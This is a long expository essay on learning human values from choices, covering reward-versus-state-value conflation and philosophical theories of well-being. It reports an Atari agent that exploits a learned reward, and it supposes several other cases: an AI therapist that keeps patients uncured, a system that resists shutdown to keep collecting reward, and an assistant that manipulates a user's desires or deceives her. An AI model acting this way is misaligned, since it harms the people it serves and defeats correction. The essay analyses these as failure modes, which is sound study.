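Theorem 3 combines the two results. If people's state values are the optimal ones and the learner fits its scores in this way, the learned policy in the three-state example is always the worst one when $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. This threshold is only about 1.01 for $\epsilon = 1/100$. Longer trajectories contain more of the true rewards, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and state value, but the table shows that even a small share of state value can produce a bad policy.

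### How far the result reaches

The paper acknowledges that Theorem 1 covers only one example, and that its definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and state value. It leaves a more general theorem to future work, but names two features that should make an environment sensitive to this error: some highly rewarding states are hard to revisit, and some states with high state value but poor reward are easy to revisit.

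The best evidence outside the formal example comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded the top of the ladder because it was on the way to the key, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The reward there was always available, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

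Their other two cases are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist has patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder practise resisting a compulsion for gradually longer periods. If the learned function rewards each short success, the system gets more reward from a patient who keeps resisting for one minute at a time than from one who is cured. In the second, people want a system to shut down, and the system gets some reward for steps towards shutdown. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

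Rewarding a means can be harmless. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best, and designers use such rewards because they speed up learning. Developers can also notice a bad result and correct it, as a provider surely would with the therapist. The three authors object that each correction may leave the system some other means to pursue.

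In their later paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) concede that most known examples of systems exploiting a faulty objective are benign, and that people can typically fix the objective. They argue that this changes when a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, and prove that catastrophe follows under certain conditions. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. The three-state example is therefore best read as a warning about a learned objective that nobody revises, and is weaker evidence about an assistant whose owner can complain after a week of rehearsals.

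### Separating goals from beliefs

If the trouble is that the learner ignores people's foresight, it could fit a reward function and a state-value function together, using the bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this can work even when people are wrong about how the world behaves. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures.
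- The person prefers one trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from it, and they imagine that its influence on events eventually fades.

In that case, if a reward function and a state-value function together reproduce all the person's choices between trajectories, the reward function ranks complete futures correctly. The person's false beliefs are reflected in the state values instead.

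In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued the other corners highly. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was even slower when state values were larger.

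Comparing trajectories that end in the same state helps because the state values cancel. Ana's assistant could ask her to compare two months that leave her playing equally well, one with lessons and one without. If she would rather keep the money, lessons are only a means for her. But it is hard to make the end states match. If the lessons also brought her closer to a teacher who might recommend her to an orchestra, the two months would end in different states. Marklund and Van Roy themselves regard it as a strong assumption that reward depends only on a state the learner can observe.

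Their method also assumes that people choose in a particular way. Some people may instead judge a trajectory by how far each step falls short of the best one available. If they do this with false beliefs about the world, the bootstrapped model can learn the wrong reward function too.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the opposite approach, getting people to choose in the way the learner assumes. With nine people in each group, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting only the rewards on the path. Training, with ten people in each group, also moved choices significantly in that direction. But the reward functions learned from the trained group's choices were worse than those learned from untrained people's choices, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of determining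 rewards from that kind of choice. They left tests of the bootstrapped model to future work.

Two other methods account for people's foresight, but neither tests whether a learner can recover their ends. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that people add an estimate of future reward when they compare trajectories, but it trains the system's behaviour directly from the comparisons and never produces a reward function. *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback after people have seen a simulated outcome of their decision. Someone who consults a shopping chatbot, for example, would rate the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out, so training would reward the chatbot less for raising false expectations. But the outcome a person sees may itself be a means, so the learner could still mistake a means for an end at this later stage.

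### Recording why something is valued

Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that utility functions cannot record why a person values something. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. A utility function can give high scores to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it cannot represent that she values the first because of the second.

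A system that observes a woman getting a flu vaccine may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she does it to avoid flu. If it knew her reason, it could predict that she would welcome anything else that prevents flu, including products that don't exist yet. De Font-Reaulx thinks people predict one another's values in this way. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values being healthy.

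His proposal splits the value of an outcome $o$ into two parts:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first part, $r(o)$, is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. Each *Impact* term is the difference $o$ makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs. Here $V$ is the person's total valuation of an outcome, not the state value of the previous examples.

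Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so the Impact term is 10. If the injection is worth −1 because her arm will hurt, then being vaccinated is worth 9 to her in total. If she finds out that she is already immune, the Impact term drops to 0, leaving only the −1 for the sore arm. State value, as reinforcement learning defines it, would not show this change, because a vaccinated person has the same prospects whether or not she was already immune.

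De Font-Reaulx suggests representing these relations as a network of the person's beliefs about causes and effects. He reports no experiment with it, and he leaves open whether a system should promote something a person values only because of a false belief. Even so, the formula shows what is missing from the score Ana's assistant gave to lessons. A score of 2 could mean that $r$ is 2 and the Impact term is 0, or that $r$ is −1 and the Impact term is 3. If lessons no longer improve her playing, the assistant should keep booking them only in the first case.

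### A condition that always holds

De Font-Reaulx's formula cannot represent a condition. An Impact term measures how one outcome changes the probability of another. Ana's caring about music changes what playing is *worth* to her, but $r(o)$ is a single number that stays the same whatever she cares about. The work discussed so far is about means, so the following case is an illustration, not a published result.

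Suppose a film is worth 8 to Ana on any evening. Her assistant considers two hypotheses about the violin. The first is that playing is worth 10 whether or not she cares about music. The second is that playing is worth 10 if she cares about music and 0 otherwise. The logistic model gives these probabilities that she will play instead of watching the film.

| Hypothesis | While she cares | While she does not care |
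|---|---|---|
| Playing is worth 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Playing is worth 10 if she cares | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

If all the assistant's data come from times when she cares, the two hypotheses fit every evening equally well. Five evenings were nearly enough to settle whether she preferred playing to films, but even 5,000 evenings would leave the odds between these two hypotheses unchanged, because the condition never varies in the data.

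An evening when she has lost interest in music would be far more informative. If she watches a film that evening, the odds shift by a factor of about 8 towards the hypothesis with the condition, and a second such evening brings the total to about 70. Instead of waiting for this to happen, the assistant could ask about a time when her interest lapsed, or offer her a choice now about a possible future lapse, such as a weekly slot in a practice room that she would get only if she stopped caring about music. On the first hypothesis, the slot would still be worth having. The assistant could also put her off music and see what she did, but that would mean changing her interests in order to study them.

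Real data often contain some variation, but not enough. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) used the routes that simulated travellers took through a network modelled on Shanghai's roads to infer how much weight the travellers gave to different values. Correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. A condition that never fails is the extreme case, since it is present every time the thing that depends on it is.

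These observations also separate the hypotheses only if Ana's choices show what is good for her. Someone who thinks playing is good for her regardless of her interest would also predict that she will watch films once she loses interest, but would say that she is then missing something. The logistic model rules out that possibility by assumption, because it treats whatever she chooses more often as worth more. Her answer about the practice room is somewhat better evidence, since it shows what she thinks would be good for her at a time when she would not choose it. But whether her present opinion should count for more than her later indifference is a question about well-being that the model cannot settle.

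### Putting the condition into the state

Suppose the assistant has seen Ana's interest in music lapse a few times and now includes in the state whether she cares about it. Playing scores 10 when she cares and 0 when she does not, and films score 8 in both cases. The assistant then correctly predicts how she will spend her evenings, whether or not she is interested.

But the assistant also uses these scores to decide what to do, and it can influence whether she cares. Suppose the earlier plan to revive her lost interest with a month of playlists and reminders lowers the score of each of 30 evenings from 8 to 5. If she then played every evening for the rest of the year, the total would be $30 \times 5 + 335 \times 10 = 3{,}500$, compared with $365 \times 8 = 2{,}920$ if the assistant left her alone with her films. So the assistant starts nagging her. If it maximized the long-run average, as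 in the three-state example, no temporary drop in the scores could deter it, because a temporary drop has no effect on an average over an unlimited future.

The remedies for confusing means with ends do not help here. A learner that separated reward from state value perfectly would assign no reward to Ana's caring about music itself, but it would still pursue her caring as a means to the rewarded state in which she both cares and plays. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives the same result if "Ana plays while caring" is one of the further outcomes. With an 88% chance that she plays when she cares and practically none when she doesn't, her caring has an Impact of about 1.8 points an evening. A system that maximizes these scores would therefore promote her caring in order to produce high scores, although Ana does not care about music in order to make playing worthwhile.

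Petersen describes a related danger, which is that a learner able to revise its own utility function has a reason to move towards one that is easier to satisfy, much as people decide they never wanted what they could not get. Ana's assistant gets the same benefit by changing what she wants instead of changing its own scores.

These scores assume the whole reading of her case, but her choices fit the conditional reading equally well. One way to remove the incentive is to use two records of her interest. The assistant would predict her behaviour from the interest she will actually have, but score each plan by the interest she would have had if the assistant had not interfered. The 30 evenings of nagging then lead to 335 evenings of playing that score nothing, so the plan scores far below the films. A plan to put her off music while she still loves it would also score worse, since the playing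 she missed would still count at 10. However, the assistant must estimate what she would have cared about without its interference, which it never observes. This method would also give no credit to a plan for reviving her interest, even if Ana had asked for one.

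## What subjectivists say is good for a person

Subjectivists about well-being hold that nothing can be good for a person unless she cares about it. Ana's assistant depends on this claim when it gives her playing a score of 0 on evenings when she has no interest in music. Subjectivists also hold that caring about something in the right way is enough to make it good for the person who cares. Some of their opponents agree that caring is necessary but deny that it is enough, so showing that it is necessary does not establish subjectivism.

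### The definition

Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, states the view exactly. A *pro-attitude* is any favourable attitude, such as wanting something, liking it or being pleased about it. Heathwood calls a pro-attitude satisfied if its object exists or happens, or if the person believes that it does. According to subjectivism, a thing is good in itself for a person if and only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

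- the person has a satisfied pro-attitude of the relevant kind towards it;
- it consists at least partly in the person's having a satisfied pro-attitude of that kind towards something.

Subjectivists disagree about which attitude is relevant. They need the second condition for goods such as pleasure. If Ana is pleased with how she played, one can say that either the playing or her pleasure in it is good for her. She does not need a further attitude toward her own pleasure. The attitude has to be satisfied because merely wanting something does nobody any good. For simplicity, Heathwood leaves out the version with hypothetical attitudes, which is needed for theories about what people would want if they knew more.

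The definition does not limit what people may have these attitudes towards. An objectivist, in Heathwood's sense, holds that at least one thing is good for people even if it meets neither condition.

### The resonance constraint

The main argument for subjectivism starts from Peter Railton's 1986 claim that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person "would find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware (quoted by Heathwood in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Philosophers call this the *resonance constraint*. Heathwood's version says that nothing is good in itself for a person unless it meets one of the two conditions above.

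Heathwood supports the constraint with two cases. Ira is a happy autistic man who likes hiking, baseball and classical music, and prefers to enjoy them alone. In his twenties he keeps up friendships because people have told him he should. They give him no pleasure and nothing else he wants, and he eventually lets them lapse. Doualy sees knowledge on Frankena's list of goods and dutifully takes a course in medieval Japanese history. She masters the subject but never finds it interesting or useful. Heathwood thinks that neither of them gained anything. If friendship and knowledge were good for people regardless of their attitudes, Ira and Doualy should each have gained at least a little.

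He contrasts this with morality. Setting fire to a cat for fun would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it, but Ira's friendships do not seem to keep benefiting him when he has no favourable attitude to them.

Ira and Doualy both care about other things in their lives. The constraint is harder to accept in the case of Maria von Herbert, Kant's correspondent, who found nothing attractive. Under Railton's proviso, some things can still be good for Maria because they would attract her if she were rational and aware. Heathwood's version rules this out because it uses her actual attitudes.

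Even if the constraint is true, some rivals of subjectivism satisfy it. Heathwood credits Guy Fletcher with the idea that friendship may require some fondness for the friend. If every item on an objective list involved a favourable attitude in this way, the list theory would meet the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hybrid theories can meet it too. By Heathwood's definitions, these theories are neither subjectivist nor objectivist, because they hold that every good involves a favourable attitude but that only attitudes towards certain objects count.

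To get from the constraint to subjectivism, one also has to show that the things people care about can be good for them without being worthwhile. The usual test is John Rawls's example of a gifted mathematician whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for this man. Heathwood agrees, and says this seems wrong because the man's life lacks meaning, which is different from well-being. But a friend might want the man to have something better for his own sake, and that wish seems to be about his well-being.

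The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that subjectivists have the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to write one, rather than thinking it would be good because it would satisfy their desire. A subjectivist can reply that the reason people come to want something may differ from what makes it good for them. But this reply implies that people are often wrong about why their own projects benefit them.

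### The simple desire theory

The best-known subjectivist theory is the desire theory. Its simple form, as Heathwood states it, has three parts:

- Getting something one wants is good in itself, getting something one is averse to is bad in itself, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone.
- The stronger the desire or aversion, the greater the benefit or harm.
- The value of a life, or of part of a life, is the sum of these benefits and harms.

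In symbols, the value of a period of someone's life is

$$W = \sum_i s_i x_i - \sum_j a_j y_j$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of a desire, $a_j$ is the strength of an aversion, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are 1 if the thing in question happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that this month Ana wants to play in a concert (strength 6), see her brother (3) and finish a novel (2), and is averse to noise from next door (4). She gets the concert, the visit and the noise, but doesn't finish the novel. Her month is worth 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. Some desire theorists also count a frustrated desire as bad in itself, which would lower the total to 3.

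Here a desire is satisfied only if the thing really happens, and the person need not feel satisfied or even know about it.

Most desire theorists hold that getting what we want is good for us only if we want it for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel her trip, the snow does her no good. But he doubts that this restriction is always right. A father may want to see top grades on his son's school report only as a sign of something else, yet seeing them seems good for him.

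Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count when a person's desires change. Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but dreads the idea when the day arrives. It seems best for him to stay on the ground, however long he held the earlier desire. R. M. Hare therefore counted only desires about what happens while the person has them. But if the man will spend years regretting that he didn't jump, perhaps those later desires about the past should count. Heathwood suggests that a desire theory might count desires about the present and the past but ignore those about the future.

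Adding up benefits over time helps the theory explain what is good for babies. Richard Kraut objects that it is good for a baby to start learning a language, although no baby wants to. Heathwood replies that a child who learns to talk will satisfy more desires later. A value learner could not discover this from the baby's choices, so it would have to predict desires the child does not yet have.

The theory also leads to a paradox. Suppose a man who loathes himself wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has everything he wants, so by the theory he is not badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so he is badly off.

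### Desires that never touch a life

Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Years later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. The theory also implies that a person's life goes better if their desires about what happens after their death are fulfilled.

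Some desire theorists accept this result. Others count only desires about a person's own life. Mark Overvold, for instance, counted only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a fan's desire for a team to win, which can matter to the fan as much as anything. T. M. Scanlon's proposal to count only achieved aims has the same drawback, because a fan who watches the team win has not achieved the win.

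Heathwood would require awareness instead. In one version of his proposal, a person benefits if they want something, it happens, and they are aware of it. In the other, they need only want it and believe that it is happening. In both versions, the fan benefits from the victory, but nobody benefits from the recovery without knowing about it.

Subjectivist theories differ over Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who dies happy, never learning that his wife was unfaithful, his children despised him and his partner was robbing him. If believing that his desires were satisfied is enough, the deception did not make him worse off. Heathwood is unsure about the example but favours this belief-only version. It would be a dangerous target for an AI assistant. If Ana longs for her old quartet to play together again, a lie that she never discovers would be as good for her as a real reunion, and much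 easier to arrange. If the reunion also has to happen, the lie would do her no good.

### Addiction and genuine attraction

Parfit's other well-known case is an objection to adding up benefits. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Taking the drug is neither pleasant nor painful, but going without it soon becomes extremely painful, and the supply will never run out. According to the simple theory, the injection would benefit you, because you would satisfy a strong desire every morning.

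Parfit concludes that the theory should count only *global desires*, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without drug addiction, so on this theory the addiction is worse for them. But animals and small children have no global desires, and some adults may never form any. Another proposal is to count only desires that a person wants to have. This excludes an addict's unwanted desire for the drug, but it also excludes unreflective people's desires for most of what they enjoy.

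Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that "desire" has two senses, behavioural and *genuine attraction*, and that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. In the *behavioural* sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something freely wants to do it. In the sense of genuine attraction, people want what appeals to them and they view with some enthusiasm. Justin Gosling describes longing for a walk on a fine day and going instead, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. In the behavioural sense he wanted to make the visit, but it did not appeal to him.

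Parfit does not say that the drug appeals to the addict, and if it doesn't, Heathwood's theory implies that the injections are no benefit. The distinction also handles several other cases:

- A man who is dying for the last slice of pizza gives it to his friend because he thinks he should. He does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he acts against his own interest.
- A smoker resists his cravings for a month. At every moment he does what he is most disposed to do, but he has a bad month.
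- Lois overhears visitors to a museum saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else that day, but forming the desire does not make her day better.

The distinction also fits the resonance constraint, because Railton writes of what is "attractive" and can "engage" someone, and a person can be disposed to do something without finding it attractive or being engaged by it.

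If the drug does appeal to the addict, and still has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the injections are good for them. He thinks the case is then more like introducing somebody to a new hobby than like real addiction, which damages people's health, work and relationships.

One may object that Heathwood excludes too much, since a perfectly calm being that sets out to win at chess seems to do better by winning. Heathwood replies that people who think so are probably imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who does find things appealing. A being that pursued victory without caring whether it won would get nothing out of winning. At most, he says, winning would be good for it in the way oil is good for a car.

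### What choices reveal about attraction

The choice model used in value learning measures desire in the behavioural sense. If the man with the pizza gives away the last slice 95 times out of 100, the logistic model, with his reliability fixed at 1, scores giving it away about 3 points above eating it. If Heathwood is right, eating it was better for him each time, so observing more of these choices would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking of what is good for him.

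Taking account of foresight, as Marklund and Van Roy do, could help explain the smoker's choice, because he abstains for the sake of his later health. It would not help explain why the man gives away his slice of pizza, since doing so brings him no later reward. A model that explains every choice by present or expected reward therefore has to treat the gift itself as rewarding.

The learner also cannot simply discard choices that people make on principle. Heathwood points out that most people feel some pleasure when a friend gets something nice, and some guilt when they take it themselves. If both feelings are strong enough, giving the slice away can be best for the giver. The learner has to learn how much each outcome appeals to the man, which can differ between two people who always make the same choice.

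Heathwood notes that people take pleasure in something when they are genuinely attracted to it and believe it is happening. Ana's assistant could therefore get better evidence from how she reacts to news. If her teacher cancels and she is delighted to have the evening free, the lesson probably did not attract her much, even though she books one every week. Her reactions would still be imperfect evidence, since people hide disappointment and misjudge what they feel. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but thinks that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of well-being is true.

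### The object and satisfaction readings

If Ana wants to play and gets to play, a desire theorist can explain what is good for her in two ways. On the *object reading*, playing is good for her because she wants it. On the *satisfaction reading*, the combination of her desire and its fulfilment is good for her. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg drew this distinction in 1996. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) follows Eden Lin in calling these the object view and the combo view. Pallies finds the object view more natural, but says that his argument does not depend on it.

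The choice matters a great deal for a system that can change what people want. Suppose Ana has a desire of strength 10 to play in an orchestra and a 20% chance of getting in. Her assistant could gradually replace this desire with one she can always satisfy, a desire of strength 8 to play a phone game. She has no interest in the game now and would play it only if the assistant changed her desires. The figures below are her expected benefits, with frustrated desires counted as 0.

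| How the outcomes are scored | Leave her desire alone | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reading | 2 | 8 |
| Object reading, using the desires she has now | 2 | 0 |
| Object reading, using the desires she would have afterwards | 0 | 8 |

On the satisfaction reading, the replacement is a clear improvement, because a satisfied desire for a phone game is as real a good as a satisfied desire for music. If frustration also counts as bad, the case for replacement is even stronger, because leaving her alone would be worth 2 − 8 = −6.

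The object reading protects Ana only if it uses her present desires. If she wants to be in an orchestra, a future in which she happily plays a phone game does not contain what she wants. But people's desires also change without interference. Becoming a doctor does not leave a woman badly off at forty if she is glad of it, even though she wanted at fifteen to be a footballer. Heathwood discusses the suggestion that some desires are *conditional on their own persistence*, meaning that people want them satisfied only if they still have them when the time comes. The woman's desire to be a footballer was probably like that. Ana's desire to be in an orchestra may be too, but she may also want to remain someone who loves music, and that desire counts against replacing the orchestra with the phone game. A learner would have to find out which of her desires she would be content to outgrow.

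People also change their own desires when they can't get what they want. The economist Amartya Sen argued that beggars and people in oppressive marriages may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that it would be a serious mistake to conclude they have lost little. Wayne Sumner regards such *adaptive preferences* as the main reason to doubt any subjective theory. Heathwood replies that hardly anyone can stop minding such a life entirely. He adds that deprived people who desire little have few strong desires to satisfy, so a desire theory can agree that they would be better off wanting more and getting it.

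These replies are reasonable for beggars, but they work only if people adapt incompletely and their new desires are weak. Ana's assistant might be much better at changing her desires than she is at resigning herself, and could give her new desires as strong as the old ones. The second reply also assumes that having more satisfied desires makes a life better, which is the same assumption that favors the phone game.

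### Satisfaction with life, judgements, values and pleasure

Several subjectivists replace desire with another attitude. Sumner bases well-being on people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole, provided that satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. His theory resembles a theory of global desires, and Michael Plant treats it as one. Both theories base well-being on a person's attitude to their whole life instead of adding up its moments, so they have trouble accounting for the well-being of babies and animals, which never consider their lives as a whole. People's attitudes to the same life can also change. A violinist might be satisfied at thirty with having given up everything for music and bitter about it at sixty, and defenders of the theory have to explain which attitude counts.

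Dale Dorsey explains what is good for people by their beliefs about what is good, and Valerie Tiberius explains it by the fulfilment of their values. These theories improve on the simple desire theory in the case of a smoker who hates his craving, because he does not value smoking. But Heathwood worries that they leave out small pleasures. Watching two puppies play for a few minutes improves someone's day, even if puppies have nothing to do with that person's values.

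Pallies objects that approval without pleasure is not enough to make something good for a person. In his example, Eva walks to work through the park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure of any kind in them. Pallies says she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped approving of them.

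The case is a stronger objection to judgement theories than to Tiberius, who doubts that people really value something they have no emotional investment in. The example also favours Pallies because Eva picked up her opinion as a child without thinking about it. Someone who spends months caring for a dying parent may take no pleasure in it and still value it deeply, and it is less obvious that they would lose nothing by ceasing to value it.

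Pallies's own theory, hedonic subjectivism, is that attitudes make a thing good for a person when the person is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad when the person is disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, so if solar flares merely caused Ana to feel pleasure, she would not be taking pleasure in them. The theory differs from hedonism because the thing itself is good for her, so a real friendship gives her something that a convincing simulation would not. Pallies offers it as an account of how attitudes affect well-being, and leaves open whether some things are good for people regardless of their attitudes.

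To apply these theories to Ana, her assistant would need different data for each.

| What matters | What the assistant would need to know |
|---|---|
| Authentic satisfaction with life | How she rates her whole life on many occasions, whether she knew the relevant facts, and whether anyone had pressured her |
| Global desires | How she ranks complete courses of life, such as decades as a musician or as a teacher |
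| Judgements | What she sincerely says is good, with enough questions to separate her opinions from repeated advice |
| Values | What she stands by over the years, feels strongly about, and uses to plan |
| Taking pleasure in things | What her pleasant experiences are about, and whether those things really happen |

A record of how happy Ana feels would not be enough for any of these theories, including the last. It would show when she was pleased, but not whether she was pleased about the music, the applause or the end of the concert.

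### Degrees of well-being within one life

A learner also has to know how much each thing benefits a person, because it will have to weigh a large benefit in one year of a life against small benefits in many other years. Choices provide only part of this information. Heathwood notes that if desire is a disposition to choose, it is natural to define the stronger desire as the one for the option the person would pick first. That definition ranks desires but doesn't measure how much stronger one is than another.

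The logistic model gives distances in points, but those distances depend on how reliable we assume the person is. If Ana picks a lesson over a free hour 88% of the time, the lesson could be 2 points better for her if her reliability is 1, or 1 point better if it is 2. If she chooses more carefully on leisurely Sundays than on tired evenings, her scores from those times would be on different scales.

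Choices do not show where the zero point between good and bad lies, either. Pallies describes violinists playing at a party, all too absorbed to notice whether anyone is listening. Newbie expects people to ignore her and would love an audience. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate not to have one. Being heard is very good for Newbie (say, 10) and makes little difference to Diva (0). Being ignored makes little difference to Newbie (0) and is very bad for Diva (−10). The gap is 10 for both, so the choice model predicts that they will choose identically.

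The choice of zero point can change which of two lives has the higher total. Suppose one life has 1,000 evenings worth 1 each and another has 2,000 evenings worth 0.4 each. The totals are 1,000 and 800, so the shorter life is better. If we add 1 to the score of every evening, choices between any two evenings stay the same, but the totals become 2,000 and 2,800, so the longer life is better.

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits even if we could measure them perfectly. J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature like an oyster, with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain, that lives for an immense time. If its small benefits add up, its life eventually becomes better than the best human life. Heathwood accepts this conclusion. He starts with an excellent life of 100 years and compares it with a life twice as long in which each year is 95% as good. The longer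 life seems better, and repeating the step leads to a life of 1,638,400 years, which he takes to be the oyster's.

His numbers do not produce a life like an oyster's. After the 14 doublings his argument requires, each year is still 49% as good as a year of the original life, and it would take 90 doublings to get below 1%. The argument does not depend on the exact numbers, though, and anyone who rejects its conclusion must say at which step doubling the length of a life stops being worth a 5% loss in the quality of each year.

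Asking people to rate their lives as a whole avoids the addition, but such ratings are unstable. Heathwood cites research in which patients' ratings of a painful medical procedure depended on how it felt at its worst moment and at its end, not on how long it lasted. Ed Diener and colleagues found the same pattern in people's assessments of entire lives. In 1987, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published experiments in which people reported more satisfaction with their lives after finding a dime on a copying machine, sitting in a pleasant room or watching the German football team win. Sumner could say that satisfaction caused by finding a dime is not properly informed, but Ana's assistant would then have to estimate how she would have rated her life if she had not found the dime.

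## From actual desires to informed ones

To estimate how Ana would have rated her life if she had not found the dime, her assistant has to replace an attitude she has with one she would have had in better conditions. Philosophers call this *idealization*. Most of the best-known subjectivist theories rely on it, because people want things that will not benefit them and fail to want things that would. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Another person doesn't want pineapple, but only because he has never tasted it.

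The woman's choices would mislead a value learner no matter how many it observed. If her informed desires determine what is good for her, the learner needs to learn what she would want if she were informed, but all its evidence comes from her as she actually is.

### How Brandt and Railton idealize

In 1979 Richard Brandt described a procedure that he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. It exposes a person's present desires to the facts.

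1. The person calls to mind the available information that bears on a desire.
2. They do this repeatedly and vividly, at times when the information could affect the desire.
3. Some desires fade and others may appear. Those that remain are rational, and what is good is what the person rationally desires.

Nobody may praise, scold or advise the person during this process, so only facts and logic can change their desires. Suppose Ana wants to join a touring orchestra because she imagines the concerts. If she would lose that desire after repeatedly picturing forty weeks a year of hotels and coaches, then joining would not be good for her.

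A theory of this form has a problem when the information is complete, because a fully informed person has different needs. Ana wants to hear a quartet on Friday, and it would be good for her to look up when the concert starts. If she knew everything, she would have no desire to look it up. She might also long to work on a problem in acoustics that means nothing to her now.

Peter Railton's version, from 1986, avoids both results by asking the informed person for advice. Imagine an Ana who is fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning. She considers the situation of the actual Ana. A person's good, in Railton's formula, is "what he would want himself to want" from that standpoint. If $A$ is the actual Ana and $A^+$ the informed one, the two theories differ as follows:

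- on the simple informed-desire theory, $x$ is good for $A$ if and only if $A^+$ wants $x$;
- on Railton's theory, $x$ is good for $A$ if and only if $A^+$ wants $A$ to want $x$.

The informed Ana doesn't want to look up Friday's concert herself, but she wants the actual Ana to. Philosophers call the informed Ana an *Ideal Advisor*. Brandt defines a person's good by the desires that survive the therapy, whereas Railton defines it by the desires an advisor recommends, which may be quite unlike the advisor's own.

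Both theories try to satisfy the resonance constraint, which connects people's good to their motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds this connection undeniably attractive, since it is hard to see why people should care about their own good if it need have nothing to do with what moves them. Idealization makes the connection less direct, because the motives that count are ones a person might never have.

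Full information also corrects only some of the desires people find suspect. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, discusses Richard Kraut's example of a man who spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can, with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. Woodard adds that the man gets no pleasure from it. He does not seem to have any facts wrong, so full information might leave his desire unchanged.

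### Is idealization objectivism in disguise?

Woodard also mentions the worry that informed-desire theories are a kind of "closet objectivism". Correcting people's desires may make sense only if some things are more worth desiring than others. David Enoch developed this objection most fully in 2005, and Sobel's paper replies to him.

Enoch's central comparison is with a watch. We clean a watch and charge its battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to improve the watch. Subjectivists hold that desires make things good for people, so Enoch thinks they have no reason to improve desires either. Subjectivists could reply that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but Enoch objects that many theories could match our judgements about cases,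 and that a theory needs a further rationale. They could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value.

He concedes that his argument does not apply to subjectivists who aim to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, present their theories as revisions of this kind.

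Sobel's main reply is that idealization does have an independent fact to get right, but that fact is what the option would be like, not a fact about value. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour the taster will prefer or assuming that any flavour deserves to be preferred. The taster only has to respond to the real flavours. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is not responding to the real option, because the marriage she wants differs from the one she would get. Sobel takes from Henry Sidgwick the idea that the desires that count are those of someone with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like.

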